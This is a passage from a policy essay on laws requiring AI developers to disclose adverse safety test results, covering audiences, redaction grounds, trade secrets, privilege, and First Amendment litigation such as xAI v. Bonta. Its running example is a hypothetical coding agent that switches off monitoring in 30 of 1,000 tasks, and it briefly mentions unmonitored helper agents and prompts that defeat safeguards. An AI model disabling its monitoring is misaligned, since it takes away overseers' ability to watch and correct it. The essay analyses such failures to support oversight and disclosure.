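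A regulator could also test the remedies. For each new model, it could randomly choose half of the optional safety tests and promise not to penalise the developer for anything those tests revealed, as long as the developer reported it promptly. If developers ran far more of the protected tests over several years, fear of penalties must have been holding them back, and lawmakers should extend the protection. If they ran both kinds often and at similar rates, the protection would be unnecessary. If they ran few of either, the obstacle would more likely be cost or lack of interest, and only compulsory tests would produce the missing results.

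## What may be withheld, and who should receive the results

A developer has less to fear from a bad result if only a regulator reads it than if customers, rivals and critics do too. Limiting the audience may therefore keep companies testing, but it also leaves fewer people able to act on the findings. Supporters of disclosure disagree about how to balance these effects. Giving different audiences different parts of a result would resolve some of the disagreement, because revealing that a test went badly is usually much safer than revealing how to reproduce the failure.

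### What each audience could do with a bad result

Suppose a developer claims that its coding agent stays within the limits users set, but the agent then switches off monitoring in 30 of 1,000 long tasks in a test. If the developer published this result, researchers could compare it with other companies' figures, journalists could ask about the original claim, and voters could press for stricter rules. People who distrust the regulator could judge the result for themselves. However, attackers would learn which agent is easiest to misuse, and many readers would take 3% in a deliberately difficult test to mean 3% in ordinary use.

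A regulator with the right powers could demand the logs, order a repair, and compare reports from several developers. It could also receive details that are unsafe to publish. But officials may lack the time or expertise to read what they get, as the EPA's backlog of chemical notices showed. A file holding every developer's most dangerous findings would also be an obvious target for spies.

An outside evaluator can better check whether the 3% figure is right, by rerunning the test in other setups and reading what the agent did. But the evaluator can't order a fix, and a confidentiality clause may prevent it from warning anyone who can. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* suggests agreeing in advance on when an evaluator may raise a serious concern with a government body, through a largely unredacted report written for that purpose.

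Customers can often protect themselves faster than a regulator can protect them. A bank that learned of the result could act that same afternoon to stop the agent from changing security settings. But customers have less use for a result about harm to other people. A popular model also has so many business customers that a notice to all of them would soon become public.

Companies train models in similar ways, so rival developers that received an adverse result could check their own models for the same fault. But they could also use the result in their advertising, or copy a technique that the report revealed. Regular private exchanges between competitors also raise antitrust concerns, especially if the companies discuss delaying products. A neutral body could reduce these problems by describing the fault to rivals without naming the developer, much as NASA removes identifying details from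 pilots' safety reports before publishing them.

### Five grounds for withholding

Some results contain information that would help a reader do harm. The developer can usually publish the measurement and withhold that information. For example, it could report that novices completed a restricted laboratory task twice as often with the model as without it, and give only the regulator the task, the prompts and the answers. A would-be attacker could still learn from the published result which model to try, so there is a case for delaying publication until the developer has added safeguards. The withheld details should go to very few people. If each recipient has an independent 2% chance of leaking them in a year, the chance of at least one leak is about 4% with two recipients and 18% with ten.

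Unfixed security weaknesses need to be kept secret only for a limited time. Researchers who find a flaw in ordinary software often tell its maker first and publish after a deadline, commonly 90 days. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* reports that METR found a bug at Anthropic that left some helper agents unmonitored, and that Anthropic fixed it in less than 24 hours. Before fixing such a bug, a developer could announce that it had found a gap in its monitoring and would describe the gap by a stated date. Some AI weaknesses, such as a way of phrasing requests that defeats a model's safeguards, take much longer to fix. In those cases, the developer should have to justify each extension of the deadline to a regulator. Otherwise, it could keep a result secret indefinitely by not fixing the problem.

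A trade secret is information that gives a company an advantage because competitors don't know it. Hattingh (2026) explains in *xAI's Trade Secrets Challenge and the Future of AI Transparency* that companies can more easily claim this protection for specific instructions than for general facts, because instructions let a rival copy the work. A developer can therefore report that its filter missed 40 of 1,000 forbidden requests without revealing how it built the filter. American law can also protect the knowledge that an approach failed, since knowing this would save a rival from wasting money on it. That might justify secrecy about an unsuccessful training method, but it is a poor reason to hide a danger in a product on sale, where the secret is valuable mainly because customers don't know it.

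Companies readily claim trade secrets when they lose nothing by doing so. Oregon makes drug manufacturers report the reasons for large price rises to a state agency, which publishes the reports but leaves out trade secrets unless the public interest requires their release. By May 2020, manufacturers had made 4,865 trade-secret claims in 1,112 reports, more than four per report. By December 2023, the total had passed 10,500 and the agency had released none of the information, according to *Pharmaceutical Research and Manufacturers of America v. Stolfi* (Koh and Bea, 2025), a federal appeal ruling on the law. The figures don't show how many claims were valid, but an AI law could discourage weak ones by requiring a reason for each and having officials check a random sample.

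Legal privilege protects confidential communications between a client and a lawyer about legal advice. The US Supreme Court held in *Upjohn v. United States* (1981) that it does not protect the underlying facts. If a lawyer writes a memo about whether a failed safety test could lead to lawsuits, the developer can withhold the memo and still disclose the score. A disclosure law should state expressly that privilege does not cover test results, because a company might otherwise route its tests through lawyers. Meta's employees said the company had advised researchers to do this.

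Sharing privileged documents with a regulator can also make them available to people suing the company. Congress removed this risk for banks, which can give such documents to their supervisors without losing the privilege against anyone else. A similar rule would make AI developers less reluctant to hand over complete files.

Finally, a result may include other people's confidential information, such as users' conversations or details of a customer's computer systems. If an agent deleted files during a trial at a hospital, the developer could publish that it happened "at a healthcare customer" and give the hospital's name to the regulator. Confidentiality here protects the hospital, so the developer shouldn't be able to invoke it if the hospital agrees to disclosure.

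For the coding agent that switched off monitoring, the five audiences might receive these versions:

| Audience | What it would receive |
|---|---|
| Public | The 3% rate, the number and type of tasks, the model version, and a date for publishing the rest |
| Regulator | The full result, including transcripts and the method |
| Outside evaluator | The full result, with access to the model to repeat the test |
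| Customers | The rate, the kinds of task affected, and ways to limit the agent's permissions |
| Rival developers | A description precise enough to test for the fault, without the company's name or training methods |

### Who controls the black pen

Whether the grounds for withholding results stay narrow depends on the redaction rules. California's SB 53 lets developers redact trade secrets and sensitive security information, and it keeps trade secrets out of the state's own public reports. LawAI calls these provisions a safety valve that reduces the risk of lawsuits, but acknowledges that they may undercut some of the law's aims. SB 53 doesn't require developers to send the state an unredacted copy of their model reports, so officials can't easily tell whether a redaction was proper. The federal FRONTIER Act would fix this by giving the Commerce Department the full text.

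Contracts mostly determine what outside evaluators can report. Anthropic's Dario Amodei has proposed letting developers redact information that is security-sensitive, legally privileged, commercially sensitive or confidential to a third party, but not findings that are merely unfavourable. Anthropic has committed to this limit for its embedded evaluators.

The words "commercially sensitive" could still undo much of that commitment, because almost any unfavourable finding might reduce the company's sales. A contract could prevent this by defining the term to cover only information that would help a competitor build or improve a product. The developer could then withhold a description of its training method but not the finding that the resulting model deceives its users.

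*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* distinguishes four levels of publication. At the lowest level, the public never learns that an assessment took place. At the second, the evaluator discloses only the company, purpose and dates, which may mislead people into mistaking the assessment for an endorsement. A summary report adds the main findings and the evaluator's access and recommendations, but companies may still press to leave out a near miss, arguing that it caused no harm. A detailed report also explains the methods and evidence so readers can judge the conclusions, but it takes longer to prepare and contains more that a developer may want to remove.

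The paper recommends detailed reports in which the evaluator states whether any redactions are material to its conclusions. For example, the evaluator might write that the developer removed the names of two monitoring tools, which did not affect the conclusions, or that it removed the main evidence for the second finding, so readers cannot assess that finding. Such a statement lets readers judge how much confidence to place in the report without seeing the redacted passages, provided the developer cannot redact the statement too.

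Existing arrangements have been looser. In the investigation of the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI could redact any nonpublic information except an agreed description of the investigation's scope and terms. METR's separate *Frontier Risk Report* drew on confidential material from Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. The companies had no right to approve it, but METR removed some supporting context without marking each omission.

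### Compelled facts and compelled opinions

The First Amendment limits the American government's power to make people speak as well as its power to silence them. *First Amendment Questions for AI Transparency Laws* (Sokhansanj and Arnold, 2026) describes three standards that courts use for disclosure laws. Strict scrutiny is the default when a law dictates what someone must say. It requires the government to show that the law is narrowly tailored to a compelling interest, and few laws pass.

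Courts are more lenient toward rules that compel commercial speech, which includes advertising and, according to some courts, other information relevant to a business transaction. Under intermediate scrutiny, a disclosure rule must directly advance a substantial public interest and require no more disclosure than necessary. The most lenient standard comes from *Zauderer* (1985), a case about a lawyer's advertisements. It permits rules that require "purely factual and uncontroversial" information if they are reasonably related to a substantial interest and not unduly burdensome.

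On November 9, 2026, the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and other western states, distinguished facts from opinions in a ruling on two California climate laws. The court allowed the state to make large companies report emissions from their own operations and the energy they buy. It held that a law requiring reports on climate-related financial risks was probably unconstitutional because companies would have to make predictive and subjective judgments, according to National Law Review's *Ninth Circuit Limits California Climate Disclosure Laws*. The court also found that California probably could not require companies to report their suppliers' and customers' emissions. Mayer Brown's *U.S. Court Of Appeals For The Ninth Circuit Issues Ruling* (2026) explains that the judges considered these emissions too remote from a company's own operations for reporting them to count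 as commercial speech.

By this reasoning, California could probably require a developer to report that its agent switched off monitoring in 30 of 1,000 tasks. It would have more trouble requiring the developer to publish an opinion on how likely the agent is to cause a catastrophe. SB 53's summaries of catastrophic-risk assessments fall between the two. The state could argue that companies need only summarise work they have already done under their own frameworks, while a company could reply that this work consists largely of forecasts.

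Letting companies send their opinions to a regulator in confidence doesn't necessarily solve the First Amendment problem. In 2024 the Ninth Circuit applied strict scrutiny to a California law that made online services report on risks to children, even though the reports were confidential. But in 2025 the court upheld Oregon's drug-pricing law, which requires companies to explain their price rises. Judge Koh, writing for the majority, considered the explanations commercial speech and noted that courts have repeatedly treated publication by the state as less intrusive than forcing a company to address the public itself. Judge Bea thought the state was compelling noncommercial speech about pricing strategy.

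Neither precedent is secure. One judge in the climate case would have blocked even the reports of companies' own emissions. In June 2026 the Supreme Court asked the federal government whether the Court should hear the drug industry's appeal against the Oregon ruling (Moreno, 2026, *Justices Seek Solicitor General's Views On Drug Pricing Law*).

### xAI's challenge to California

The first major test for AI is *xAI v. Bonta*, in which Elon Musk's company xAI sued in December 2025 to block California's AB 2013. The law requires developers of publicly available generative AI to post a high-level summary of their training data. The summary must cover 12 topics, including the sources of the data and whether they contain copyrighted material or personal information (The Volokh Conspiracy, *California AI Model Training Disclosure Law Likely Doesn't Violate First Amendment*, 2026). xAI argues that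 the law compels it to speak, takes its trade secrets without compensation, and is too vague.

On March 4, 2026, Judge Jesus Bernal declined to suspend the law. He found that the summaries were probably commercial speech because they help people choose between AI models. He saw no sign in the law that California was trying to influence what xAI's models say. He applied intermediate scrutiny and considered it too early to decide whether the law required more than necessary. According to Sokhansanj and Arnold, he also warned that xAI might still win as the case developed.

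The Ninth Circuit heard xAI's appeal on November 18. *9th Circ. Doubts XAI's Challenge To Calif.'s AI Disclosure Law* (Atkins, 2026) reports that the judges seemed sceptical of the company's case and cited the drug-pricing and climate rulings. They had not published a decision by November 28, according to *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* (Popular AI, 2026). The appeal concerns only whether to suspend the law while the case continues, so California could win the appeal and still lose the case.

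Transformer's *The lawsuit that could kill all AI transparency laws* reports that a broad free-speech ruling for xAI could endanger the frontier AI laws of California, New York and Illinois. A ruling based on trade secrets or vagueness would probably threaten them less. The Knight Institute, which campaigns for free expression, does not side with xAI and argues in its brief in *xAI v. Bonta* (2026) that transparency laws help people make informed decisions as consumers and citizens.

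### When disclosure takes property

The Fifth Amendment requires the government to pay for private property it takes for public use, and the Supreme Court held in *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984) that trade secrets can be property. Bloomberg Government's *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law* (2025) quotes xAI calling AB 2013 a "trade-secrets-destroying disclosure regime". xAI's boldest claim is that the law takes its secrets outright. Hattingh knows of no one who has won such a claim over a trade secret.

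xAI's more conventional claim is that the regulation goes so far that it amounts to a taking. Courts then weigh the economic harm to the company, the public purpose of the rule, and whether the company could reasonably have expected to keep the information secret. Bernal found xAI's account of its secrets too general to support the claim. Mondaq's *When Courts Become The Regulator* points out that OpenAI and Anthropic had already posted their summaries without apparent difficulty.

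*Monsanto* is especially relevant to evaluation results because it concerned test data, including health and safety studies that pesticide makers had given the EPA. The Court held that a company had no claim over studies it submitted when the law already allowed the EPA to disclose them, but might have had a claim over studies it submitted while the law guaranteed confidentiality. An AI disclosure duty would therefore be safest if it covered only tests run after it passed. A legislature should also be careful about promising permanent confidentiality, since it might have to compensate developers if it later decided to publish their results.

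### Why test results may be treated differently from training data

A duty to report adverse results would have some legal advantages over AB 2013. A score usually reveals less about how a company built its model than a description of its data does, so the company's property claim is weaker. Hattingh adds that laws about catastrophic risk serve a more immediate public interest, and that SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act exempt trade secrets.

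If the duty applied only to results that undermine a developer's own claims, it would also resemble the rule in *Zauderer*. The lawyer in that case had advertised that clients who lost would owe no legal fees, and Ohio required him to mention that they might still owe court costs. Similarly, a developer that advertised a 99% refusal rate might have to disclose another test in which the rate was 60%. Bernal hesitated to apply the *Zauderer* standard to training data partly because AB 2013 does not correct misleading advertising.

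But judges could also be more resistant to mandatory disclosure when the results are adverse. Sokhansanj and Arnold suggest that courts may be warier of disclosures that imply a product is harmful or undercut the company's message, and adverse results do this by definition. Courts have struck down cancer warnings about the weedkiller glyphosate and the food chemical acrylamide because scientists disagreed about the risks. An AI company could likewise argue that researchers dispute what its test measured.

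A disclosure law would be easier to defend if it required only the score, the number of attempts and the set-up, and left the developer free to explain why it thinks the result means little. "The model complied with 40 of 1,000 forbidden requests" records what happened, whereas "this model is dangerous" is a conclusion that the developer may sincerely reject. Requiring results for models that never go on sale would still be harder to defend, because no customer needs them to make a purchase. California could argue that investors need them, as it did for emissions, but that argument convinced only two of the three judges in the climate case.

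### When officials have their own reasons for silence

Constitutional doubts and hazardous details make confidential reports to a regulator attractive, but the regulator and the company may hide bad news together. An official who received a warning and did nothing has a personal reason to keep it secret, and a government that wants its AI companies to beat foreign rivals may not want to embarrass them. The regulator's staff may also hope to work for those companies later. Under SB 53, the public can't request the summaries of internal risks that developers send to California's emergency office. In Oregon, the agency could release trade secrets in the public interest, but it had never done so by the time the appeals court ruled.

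A defender of confidential reporting can answer that officials can act on a danger only if they know about it. A dated report also shows later investigators what the regulator knew and when, which gives the regulator's staff a reason to take the warning seriously. Companies may be more candid in private too, though a legal duty with penalties should matter more than their goodwill.

These answers justify keeping some details confidential, but not hiding a report's existence. A regulator could publish an index showing each report's date, the developer, the kind of claim affected and when the secrecy expires. To extend the secrecy, officials would have to give written reasons, which a judge could review, as judges do when English prosecutors seek to withhold sensitive evidence.

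The index would not show whether officials had left a report off it. To catch omissions, the developer would have to send each report to a second body that doesn't answer to the regulator, such as a legislature's audit office, which could compare its copies with the index.
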